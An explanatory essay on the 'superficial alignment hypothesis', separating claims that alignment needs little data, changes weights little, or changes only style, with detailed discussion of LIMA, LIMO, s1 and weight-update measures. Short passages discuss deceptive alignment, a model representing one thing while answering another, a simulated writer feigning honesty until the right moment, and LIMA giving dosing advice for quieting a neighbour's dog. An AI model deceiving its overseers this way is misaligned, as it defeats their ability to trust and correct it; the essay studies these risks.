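# Three meanings of "superficial" in claims about alignment fine-tuning

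## The claim that alignment is superficial, and the three things it can mean

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that a large language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities while it learns to predict ordinary text. On this view, the later training, which turns the model into an assistant that answers questions helpfully and declines harmful requests, adds little beyond a manner of responding. Researchers at Meta AI and three universities named the hypothesis in 2023. Since then people have used the word "superficial" for several claims, and an experiment that tests one may have no bearing on the others.

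### How developers train an assistant

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary to come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of alternatives. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these next-token probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, is therefore a product with one factor per token:

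$$P_\theta(x) = P_\theta(x_1) \cdot P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdot P_\theta(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \cdots P_\theta(x_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_{T-1})$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that determine what the network computes. Training changes the weights, but afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the vectors that the network computes for each text. As *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes it, each of several dozen layers computes an internal state for every position in the text, using earlier positions but not later ones. The answer comes from the state at the last position after the final layer. Activations and next-token probabilities therefore depend on both the model and the particular text.

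In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights to lower the average of $-\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ over an enormous collection of text. This loss is high wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which continues text. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) note in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a base model given a question may repeat it, invent more questions, add background, or answer in a way that people don't much like.

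All training after this point is post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss but applies it to example prompts with good answers, so that the model comes to respond in question-and-answer form. Preference tuning works on whole answers. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second network, the reward model, to these judgements and then adjust the language model so that its own answers score well. They usually add a penalty for straying from a reference model, and Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the objective as

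$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(y \mid x)}[R(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_0(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $p_0$ is the reference model, $q$ is the model under training, KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. There are many variants. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for instance, learns from the pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and it is one of six methods that Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compare in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*.

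The remaining method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check determines the reward, for example by testing whether the final number matches the known solution or whether a program passes its tests. Lambert dates the term to the autumn of 2024, more than a year after the superficial alignment hypothesis appeared.

The dates matter because many authors use the word "alignment" loosely. Strictly, alignment fine-tuning is the part of post-training meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. When "alignment" refers to all of post-training, a hypothesis that sounds reasonable about politeness also has to cover training in mathematics.

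### From format to data to the inside of the model

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) defined the hypothesis as the claim that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment then shows it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when it answers people. Pretraining text includes forum threads, news reports, exam papers and film scripts, and a base model can continue any of them. The "subdistribution" is the few formats in which a helpful assistant would write, and on this view alignment picks them out.

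They then draw a corollary. If the hypothesis is correct, "and alignment is largely about learning style", then one could tune a pretrained model sufficiently "with a rather small set of examples". The corollary is the part they tested, by fine-tuning a model on 1,000 examples.

The passage already joins two claims. The definition is about what a model learns from alignment, which is format rather than knowledge, and the corollary is about how many examples it needs. The corollary follows from the definition only if a format is easy to learn. That may well be true, but it is a premise about learning that the definition doesn't include. The wording also changes from "formats" in the definition to "style" in the corollary, and the two are not quite the same. Lambert uses "format" for the way an answer is structured, including its lists and line breaks, and ties "style" more closely to tone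 and manner.

Other people widened the hypothesis further when they restated it. Lin and colleagues took it to mean that alignment mostly adopts "the language style of AI assistants". In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) addressed the version then under discussion, in which post-training as a whole gives a model "the right style and format", and judged it an over-simplification at best.

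Neither sentence in *LIMA* is about how much changes inside the model. Others added that claim later, in different ways. Lin and colleagues studied which tokens in an answer alignment affects, but concluded that it "only affects a very minor part of base LLMs", which turned a statement about positions in a text into one about the model. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, list a "parametric view" among the existing arguments for the hypothesis, which holds that adaptation is superficial because developers need to change only a few parameters (weights). Laubrock applies the hypothesis to activations, reasoning that if it is right, post-training should leave internal representations largely intact and change how the model reads them out into an answer.

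A separate argument is based on computation. Pretraining takes far more of it than fine-tuning, so *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) calls it "intuitive to assume" that fine-tuning adds less new information to a model.

Ordinary language probably also helped merge the three meanings, because a change in style sounds like a small change. Lambert recalls that RLHF early on had a reputation for being "just style transfer", and that people came to associate it with small, unimportant changes to the model. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) combines all three meanings in a single paragraph, which summarises a "Surface Alignment Hypothesis" covering small datasets, shifts in stylistic tokens and preserved semantic representations.

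### The three claims

Pulled apart, they are these:

- The *small-data claim* is that a small number of examples is enough to bring a base model to a stated level of aligned behaviour; its quantity is a count of training examples.
- The *small-change claim* is that the aligned model's weights or activations differ little from the base model's, by a stated measure; its quantity is the size of an internal difference.
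- The *style-only claim* is that the aligned model's answers differ from the base model's in form and not in content; its quantity is how much of the content changes.

Each claim leaves out something needed to test it. The small-data claim does not specify the level of behaviour or what counts as an example. In supervised fine-tuning, an example is a prompt with its answer, and in preference tuning it is a pair of answers. In RLVR, the model can make thousands of attempts at a single mathematics problem, and it is not obvious whether that is one example or thousands.

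The small-change claim needs a measure. The natural object is the weight update, the aligned model's weights minus the base model's. Zhao and colleagues compute its size for the attention matrices in each layer $l$ as

$$\Delta W^{(l)} = \sqrt{\sum_{W} \lVert W_s - W_b \rVert_F^2}$$

which means squaring every individual change, adding the squares up and taking the root ($s$ marks the fine-tuned model and $b$ the base model). One could equally count how many weights moved at all, which is the sense in which Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, use the word "small". The two measures can disagree. A million weights that each move by a hair make a small total and a large count, and a few weights that move a long way do the reverse. A comparison of activations needs one more choice, the texts on which to compare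 them.

The style-only claim needs a rule for separating form from content, and *LIMA* doesn't give one. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) offers one candidate. It counts knowledge as superficial if a model can acquire it by restyling tokens, with no effect on the model's ability to capture causal relationships between those tokens.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also describe an "inference-control view", on which adaptation is superficial because a well-designed prompt can produce the behaviour without changing the model's weights. Others call this in-context alignment. It shows what a base model can do with the right prompt, but concluding anything from this about what fine-tuning does requires a further argument.

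### One question, two answers

Lambert illustrates the differences with two models' answers to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and the aligned model is Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the Llama model by post-training. The base model continues with "George W. Bush" and then runs on with statements that Jeb Bush was governor of Florida, that John McCain was a senator, that there was an executive order and a deadline under a gambling law, and that 2009 began on a Thursday. The aligned model writes two sentences, which state that Bush was president in 2006 and that he served two terms, from January 20, 2001, to January 20, 2009.

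To test the small-data claim on this case, a researcher would set a target, such as answering correctly and stopping within two sentences on 95 of 100 new factual questions. They would then fine-tune copies of the base model on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples and find the smallest of these training sets that reaches the target. The two answers above don't show how many examples are needed, and neither does the size of Tülu's training set, since a smaller one might have done as well.

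To test the small-change claim, one would subtract one model's 405 billion weights from the other's and measure the difference, or feed both models the same nine words and compare their activations layer by layer. The models' answers are again a poor guide to the size of the change. Each token a model picks becomes part of the input for the next, so a slight difference in probabilities near the start can lead to two quite different texts.

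Only the style-only claim is about the answers themselves, and whether it holds depends on what counts as content. Both models name Bush, so if content means the answer to the question, only the form has changed. But the aligned answer also adds dates and leaves out Jeb Bush, so the claim fails even on this very easy question if content means everything an answer asserts.

Lin and colleagues give the base model the prompt plus the aligned model's answer up to some position, then compare the two models' probabilities for the next token, $P_{\text{base}}$ and $P_{\text{align}}$. The difference is the token distribution shift at that position. If both models rank "2001" first after "He served two terms in office, from January 20,", then the base model could already supply the date, and post-training added the choice to mention it. Measuring probabilities cannot settle whether a choice about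 what to mention is a matter of style.

### What hangs on the difference

If the small-data claim is true, aligning a model is cheap for anyone who has the base model's weights, and most of the work is choosing good examples. This mattered in practice in 2023, when, as Lambert recalls, "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase. He says doubt about RLHF lasted longest among open research groups, which could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. But even a short list of problems can require a lot of computation in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own attempts. By his figures, DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million on pretraining the underlying model.

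The small-change claim matters most to people who inspect models' internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for doing so, which is that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to have the goals its developers wanted. One common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they carry certain information, such as whether a statement is true. If activations barely change in post-training, a probe fitted to the base model should still work on the aligned one, and an auditor can concentrate on the small part that differs. If they change a lot, the auditor has to start again with each new version. Laubrock points to a risk to honesty. If post-training preserves the representation and changes only the readout, a model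 may represent one thing and answer another, and someone reading its answers would not know.

The style-only claim is about what a model is disposed to do. Taken literally, it implies that an aligned model would tell people the same things as its base model, but more politely. The definition in *LIMA* covers knowledge, capabilities and formats, but not dispositions, and a model can keep all its capabilities yet act very differently after fine-tuning.

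Li and Liu provide the mathematics for this. They separate capability elicitation, in which training makes behaviour more frequent that the base model could already produce in practice, from capability creation, in which it brings new behaviour within reach. For the penalised objective given earlier, the best possible $q$ satisfies

$$\log \frac{q(y_a \mid x)}{q(y_b \mid x)} = \log \frac{p_0(y_a \mid x)}{p_0(y_b \mid x)} + \frac{R(x,y_a) - R(x,y_b)}{\beta}$$

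for any two answers $y_a$ and $y_b$. Imagine a dangerous request with only two possible answers, where the base model refuses 1 time in 100. To turn that into 99 refusals in 100, the reward for refusing must exceed the reward for complying by about $9.2\beta$, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is less than one point. This is pure elicitation, since the base model could already refuse. Yet anyone who makes the request meets a model that behaves in the opposite way.

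The compliant answer still has a probability of 1 in 100. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of outcome in a small model trained against toxic text, whose earlier capabilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed". Researchers disagree about how far the same holds for RLVR. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes "substantial disagreement" over what reinforcement learning contributes beyond the capabilities a model already has from pretraining.

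## First meaning: alignment needs little data

In full, the small-data claim is that $N$ training examples are enough to bring a base model $M$ to performance $P$ on a test $T$. The smallest number that will do is

$$N^*(P, T, M) = \min \{\, |D| \;:\; \text{score}_T(M \text{ fine-tuned on } D) \ge P \,\}$$

where $D$ is a set of training examples and $|D|$ is the number of examples in it. "Alignment needs little data" means that $N^*$ is small, which is neither true nor false until someone fixes $P$ and $T$. Any base model meets a low enough target with no examples at all, and there may be no number of examples that takes it to a perfect score on a hard test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues likewise tie their own measure of superficiality to a level of performance.

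The minimum is taken over all possible sets of examples, so the claim is that some set of size $N$ works. One success proves it, while a failure shows only that one particular set was not good enough. This explains much of the disagreement below, because the studies that found little data suffices used very carefully chosen examples, while those that found more data keeps helping mostly drew theirs from standard datasets.

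The number of examples is also only a partial measure of the resources alignment fine-tuning needs. An example can be one line or several pages long, so two datasets may rank differently by token count. Neither count includes the work of finding or writing the examples.

### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's base model LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with answers, and called the result LIMA. They took 400 of these from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts vary widely, but the answers all resemble those of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, for example, they kept only answers with a score of at least 10 and a length of 1,200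 to 4,096 characters, and dropped any in the first person. The whole set has about 750,000 tokens. The wikiHow articles make up a fifth of the examples but nearly half of the tokens, going by the average lengths listed in the paper.

During training, the model's predictions on held-out text got worse while its answers got better, so the researchers couldn't use the loss to decide when to stop. Instead, they used 50 further prompts to choose the final version by hand from those saved between the fifth and tenth passes through the data.

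They then gave 300 new prompts to LIMA and to five other systems as these stood in April 2023. A second group of co-authors had written 230 of the prompts, and the other 70 came from Reddit. Crowd workers saw LIMA's answer next to a rival's and chose the better one, or marked neither as significantly better. *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, lists the win and loss rates in a footnote, and the ties follow by subtraction:

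| Rival system | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

Alpaca 65B is the most informative comparison because it is the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from an earlier project, so only the fine-tuning data differ. The other four systems have different base models, so their wins and losses against LIMA reflect pretraining as well as alignment. Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated half of them excellent and judged that 88% met the prompt's requirements.

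To see why so few examples worked, they ran further experiments on the 7B version of LLaMA, usually with 2,000 examples because smaller sets made training less stable. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Training on Stack Exchange data, where the questions are varied, gave clearly better results than training on wikiHow data, where every prompt is a how-to question, though they acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways too. Leaving out the quality and style filters on Stack Exchange lowered the score by half a point. Adding more of the filtered data, up to 16 times as much, made no difference.

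The grading scale limits what one can conclude from that plateau. An answer needs headings, bullet points or numbered lists to get a 6, and none of the six grade descriptions mentions correctness. After a few thousand examples, more data of this kind apparently doesn't make answers more relevant, complete or well laid out, but it could have made them more accurate without raising their grades.

LIMA's training set contained only single-turn questions and answers. In 10 test conversations, the model often referred back sensibly to earlier turns, but in 6 of them it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues to the 1,000 examples and retrained from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In a similar experiment, adding six examples with explicit layout requirements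 greatly improved the model's answers to requests such as a marketing plan with named sections.

They take these jumps as evidence that the model had learned to converse in pretraining and needed only slight supervision to do so reliably. That is plausible, since 30 dialogues are too few to teach conversation from scratch. But the result also means that the first 1,000 examples, though enough for single questions, were not enough for conversations. Adding the dialogues, which increased the data by only 3%, made up most of the difference.

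Safety depends on $P$ in the same way. The training set included 13 prompts with some toxicity or malice, each with an answer that refused in part or in full. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worst where the intent was implicit. When a user asked for something that would "look natural" to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to quiet it, the model recommended an antihistamine and gave dosing instructions. Thirteen examples are therefore enough for a target of 80% but far from enough for 99%. Zhou and colleagues say that LIMA is less robust than commercial products and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak answer. Zhao and colleagues, summarising the dominant view in 2026, nonetheless describe 1,000 samples as sufficient for "robust alignment", a stronger claim than the original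 experiment supports.

### The dispute on LessWrong

The LessWrong post mainly objects to the choice of test. Its author points out that the 43% of cases in which the abstract of *LIMA* calls the model "equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4 include ties. Evaluators recorded a tie when they saw no significant difference, so a tie may hide a mild preference. The author therefore assumes that preferences follow a normal distribution, with ties in a band around the middle, and estimates how often LIMA would win if evaluators always had to choose: 64% against Alpaca, 54% against DaVinci003, 45% against Bard, 34% against Claude and 29% against GPT-4. The author thinks these figures hardly amount to competing with the state of the art. One commenter replied that GPT-4 was the best model available at the time, which makes it a very demanding comparison.

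The author also finds it strange that Meta's researchers ran no standard benchmarks, such as MMLU for general knowledge or TruthfulQA for common falsehoods. Commenters disagreed about how much this matters. One noted that MMLU measures a capability, which the usual alignment training hardly improves. Another trusted human judgement over most benchmarks, because test questions leak into training data and many benchmarks are badly designed. Both points are fair if the only question is how good an assistant LIMA is, but capability scores before and after fine-tuning would have directly tested the part of the hypothesis that capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining.

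On safety, *MetaAI* invokes Schneier's law, a saying from computer security that anyone can design a system they can't break themselves. Meta's researchers had written most of the test prompts, and they ran the 30 sensitive ones on LIMA alone. Nobody in the thread rebutted this point. Without scores for Claude or GPT-4 on the same prompts, readers can't tell whether LIMA's 80% is good or bad.

The post ends with a theoretical argument that the hypothesis is probably false. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writers, some of them malicious. A malicious writer who pretends to be honest until the right moment would produce the same fine-tuning examples as an honest one, so the examples cannot rule that writer out. The author thinks RLHF could in theory do better because it trains the model on something other than prediction. A commenter objected that ensuring good behaviour was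 never part of the hypothesis. The author replied that the argument was aimed at the corollary that a small set of examples can "sufficiently" tune a model, but conceded that *LIMA* does not define "sufficiently", so 80% safe responses might count.

Another commenter also raised reliability, arguing that "99.7% aligned" could mean that 99.7% of responses are good, which would be alarmingly low for a very powerful system that answers more than a few hundred questions. It could also mean a 99.7% chance that the system is safe on every input, which would be excellent.

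However, the theoretical argument gives no reason to think that a small set of examples is worse than a large one. A million good examples are as consistent with a deceptive writer as a thousand are, so the argument, if it works, counts against supervised fine-tuning with any amount of data.

### Performance against number of examples

Raghavendra and colleagues varied $N$ directly and used tests with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on sets of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, as far as each dataset reached. The tasks were grade-school mathematics (the GSM8K dataset, with 7,500 training problems), questions that take two steps to answer, programming, and following detailed instructions. On every task, the scores fitted a power law

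$$P = a D^{1/b}$$

where $D$ is now the number of examples and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the task and the model. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics they give $a = 18.18$ and $b = 7.28$, which means that ten times as many examples multiply accuracy by about 1.37. In programming, where $b$ is 23.43 for the same model, the factor is only 1.10.

Solving for $D$ gives $N^* \approx (P/a)^b$ for examples of this kind. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B would need about 300 examples to reach 40% accuracy, 6,000 to reach 60% and 48,000 to reach 80%. The last figure is an extrapolation, since the dataset has only 7,500 examples. The 70B model, with $a = 32.07$ and $b = 9.07$, would need about 300 for 60% and 4,000 for 80%. The claim that a few hundred examples suffice for mathematics is therefore true of the 8B model at 40% and the 70B model at 60%, but of neither at 80%.

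The exact formula is tentative. Each curve is fitted to a handful of points, too few to distinguish a power law from other slowly rising curves, and accuracy has to level off before 100%. The choice of data also changes the exponent. When Llama 3 8B learned to follow instructions from Conifer, a dataset full of detailed constraints, ten times the data multiplied its score by about 1.21, compared with 1.12 for the plainer Dolly dataset.

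Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The first solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second 46.5%. They then had GPT-4o pick the better answer to each problem, using the comparison prompt from *LIMA*. It picked the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model 0.24% of the time. Changing the scoring method reversed the result, even though the number of training examples and the test questions stayed the same. On two-step questions GPT-4o did pick the more accurate model, so such judgements are not always misleading, but they are an unreliable measure of whether 1,000 examples are enough.

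To see what the extra data improved, the researchers collected wrong answers from the base model and from versions fine-tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set, and had GPT-4o label the errors. A GSM8K answer should consist of sub-questions with their solutions, then a marker, then the final number. Errors in this format nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full set. A model fine-tuned on 100 examples therefore looks as though it has learned the task, because its answers are in the right format.

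Raghavendra and colleagues support this by showing that, across the models, the total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning errors ($r^2$ of 0.98 in mathematics) than with formatting errors (0.93). This adds little, because most wrong answers to a mathematics problem contain a reasoning error almost by definition. The more important finding is that the two kinds of error fall at different speeds, but this doesn't show where the reasoning comes from. They allow that a model may either improve its reasoning in post-training or learn to apply it effectively. In the second case, the ability could still come from pretraining.

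For their last experiment, which concerned knowledge, they collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended and included each one in the prompt. The base model correctly answered 34% of questions that required a further step of reasoning from the event. A version they had first fine-tuned on 2,700 older two-step questions answered 71%. That is a small fine-tuning set by most standards, and the model learned something more useful than a format from it.

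Lambert reaches a similar verdict on *LIMA* but accepts more of its account. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour already present in the base model. He thinks *LIMA* gets important intuitions right for the wrong reasons. A few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on a narrow set of chat evaluations, but those gains do not always carry over to harder capabilities. He says this is why Meta would not train its own Llama chat models on this dataset alone. In *Lecture 9* of his course on post-training, Lambert gives an example of how weak chat evaluations can be. In April 2024 researchers reported that a 7B model beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test in which another model judges the answers, but the result did not hold up in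 real use.

Lambert gives about 1 million prompts as a rough industry norm for excellent instruction tuning, and he cites a mathematics dataset on which performance kept improving up to 14.3 million. He still thinks most of the gain comes early, and the fitted curves support this. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the curve reaches 47% at 1,000 examples and gains only another 15 points from the next 6,500. In a later summary of his experiments, Raghavendra also says that further fine-tuning helps but that the data are expensive for what they add. The claims that alignment needs little data and that more data helps largely describe different parts of the same curve.

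### The small reasoning sets of 2025

In early 2025 two papers extended the small-data claim to competition mathematics, where most people expected to need tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) used 817 problems, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) used 1,000 questions, mostly in mathematics. Both papers fine-tuned the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on long step-by-step solutions. The *LIMO* solutions also include frequent self-checks.

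The main test was the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Ye and colleagues report a rise from 16.5% to 57.1%. Muennighoff and colleagues report a rise from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% with budget forcing, in which the program stops the model from ending its reasoning and appends the word "Wait". The starting scores differ by ten points, although both groups used the same model and problems. One group averaged 16 attempts per problem and the other took a single attempt, so naming the benchmark does not fully specify $T$.

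Training on more data did not always improve results. Ye and colleagues trained the same model on 100,000 problems from a large public collection, and its AIME score fell to 6.5%. With 114,000 examples from OpenThoughts, it reached 50.2%. The second comparison is fairer because DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, wrote the OpenThoughts solutions and was also one of the sources for *LIMO*. However, OpenThoughts also covers science, code and puzzles. Muennighoff and colleagues found no substantial gain from training on all 59,000 of their candidate examples. The selection mattered, since choosing 1,000 of them at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered AIME scores by around 30% on average.

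*s1* reports that only 53.6% of the solutions in its training set are correct, according to its own automatic grading. The model can hardly have learned its mathematics from them. More likely, it already had the mathematical ability and learned to write long solutions. The original hypothesis would predict this if writing at length counts as a format.

These small datasets still required a great deal of effort. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems and ran several strong models on them repeatedly to discard the easy ones. All the co-authors then helped analyse the solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues obtained their solutions from Google's Gemini. Models like Gemini learned to reason through large-scale training of their own; Muennighoff and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 took millions of samples. Fine-tuning on their own finished set took 26 minutes on 16 graphics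 processors. Finding good training settings can also be laborious, even with a small set. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) describes a preliminary search that produced 5,760 trained models from six datasets of about 1,000 examples each, including LIMA's.

Reaching a higher level of performance again seems to take more data. In Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on 17,000 reasoning examples reaches 63.3% on AIME, and DeepSeek's 32B model, trained on 800,000, reaches 72.6%. But the datasets differ in more than size, and another model trained on 17,000 examples reaches only 43.3%. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether 1,000 examples could match DeepSeek's result.

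Smaller models may also need far more data. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on increasing amounts of long reasoning. Accuracy on a set of 500 competition problems passed 70% and was still rising at 3.5 billion tokens, more than 4,000 times the size of LIMA's dataset. When the model was trained on short solutions instead, accuracy stalled below 55%, and going from 0.25 to 1.5 billion tokens added only about 3 points. Whether more data helps thus depends on what the examples contain, so a plateau with one kind of data can't be assumed to hold for others.

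In reinforcement learning, *LIMR* (2025) found that training on 1,389 well-chosen problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523. Developers of large models have still kept their post-training long. Lambert lists the stages for GLM-5, a Chinese model from February 2026, as supervised fine-tuning followed by separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic tasks and general behaviour. This shows that the developers found the later stages worth paying for, but not how much of the final performance the first thousand examples would have given.

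### What the starting model has already seen

Ye and colleagues call Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct their base model, but it had already been post-trained as an assistant. The same goes for *s1*. Their 817 and 1,000 examples were added to whatever post-training data Alibaba had already used, so the results show how little data it takes to improve an assistant's mathematics. They don't show how many examples a true base model would need to reach the same level.

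Pretraining has changed too. Ye and colleagues note that Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. They argue that small fine-tuning sets work only where pretraining has supplied the knowledge. To test this, they fine-tuned an older model of the same size and architecture, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the *LIMO* examples. It reached 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. Better pretraining is a reasonable explanation for the gap, but the two models had also had different post-training, so the experiment doesn't isolate pretraining as the cause.

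A similar doubt applies to models labeled "base". Pretraining text has always included questions with answers, and web pages collected since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 also contain conversations with chatbots. Many developers now finish pretraining with a phase of higher-quality text, known as mid-training, which Lambert counts as part of post-training. If that text contains instructions with good answers, the model has had some assistant training before fine-tuning begins, and $N^*$ falls because part of the data has moved to an earlier stage. A result of a thousand examples for the LLaMA of early 2023 is therefore not comparable to the same result for a base model of 2026, unless the instruction-like examples in each model's pretraining text are also counted. Few developers publish that text, so for most recent models the reported number is only a lower bound on the total number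 of instruction examples used.

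## Second meaning: alignment changes the weights only slightly

The number of training examples does not show how much training changed a model's weights. Developers of open models often publish the weights from before and after a training stage, so anyone can compute the change. It is less clear what counts as a small change.

### Four measures of an update

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, each of which turns an input vector $x$ into an output $Wx$. Let $W_0$ be one such matrix, with $n$ entries, before fine-tuning, and let $W_0 + \Delta W$ be the matrix afterwards. Researchers measure the size of $\Delta W$ in at least four ways.

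- The *relative norm* is $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F / \lVert W_0 \rVert_F$, where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
- The *share of weights changed* is $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_0 / n$, where $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_0$ is the number of entries that are not zero.
- The *rank* is the smallest $r$ for which $\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} a_i b_i^\top$. Each term responds only to the part of the input that lies along the vector $b_i$, and shifts the output along $a_i$.
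- The *storage size* is the number of bits in the shortest file from which a fixed program could rebuild the new matrix, given the old one. The true minimum is generally out of reach, but $k$ numbers of $b$ bits each give an upper limit of $k \times b$. BitDelta, for instance, manages with roughly one bit per weight.

All four measures can disagree. Take a 4096 × 4096 matrix with a norm of 64, so that a typical weight has a size of about 0.016, and apply four artificial updates in exact arithmetic:

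| Update | Relative norm | Share changed | Rank | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.0001 to every weight | 0.64% | 100% | 1 | one number |
| Add 0.01 to each weight on the diagonal | 1% | 0.02% | 4,096 | one number |
| Add random noise of about 0.0001 to every weight | 0.64% | 100% | 4,096 | 16.8 million numbers |
| Add 16 to a single weight | 25% | 0.000006% | 1 | one number and its position |

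### Few weights changed, at nearly full rank

Mukherjee and colleagues measured weight changes in ten models by subtracting developers' public checkpoints from before and after training. The training algorithms, seven in all, included DPO and several forms of reinforcement learning. Roughly 5% to 30% of the weights changed in each model. The figure was 14% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained directly from the base model with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The changes were spread fairly evenly over layers and matrices, except that the small normalisation layers hardly changed. Yet in the four models for which the paper reports rank, the updates averaged 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank.

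Supervised fine-tuning changed 85% to 94% of the weights, far more than reinforcement learning did. Further experiments suggest that this difference comes from the training data rather than the learning method. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers changed only about 9% of its weights, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own changed over 92%. The penalty for straying from a reference model, which might also have limited the changes, made almost no difference, since 30% of the weights changed with it and 31% without it.

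They also repeated two training runs from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored higher than the originals, by 1.6 points on reasoning tests in one run and 2.4 points on mathematics in the other. Over 90% of their weights matched the originals, and all of them did under a looser definition of a match. So training could reach the original performance without updating the other weights.

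Both counts depend on the tolerance, which is the largest difference at which two weights still count as equal. Mukherjee and colleagues normally set it at 0.00001. At a tolerance a thousand times stricter, the share of weights changed rises from 4% to 28% in one model, and ranges from 12% to 50% across the twelve models for which they list such figures. The looser definition in the retraining experiment allowed a difference of 0.0001. A tolerance that wide would probably also treat much of the untrained starting model as identical to the trained one, so the perfect match is less impressive than it sounds.

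The high rank is also easy to over-interpret. Scattered changes to a matrix almost always have full rank, as the diagonal update in the table shows, and so does a rank-one update with a little rounding error. A rank count treats every direction equally, whether the matrix changed a lot along it or hardly at all. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) calls for a correction, without which a rank of 99% does not show that training did something complicated.

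### What 16-bit storage leaves out

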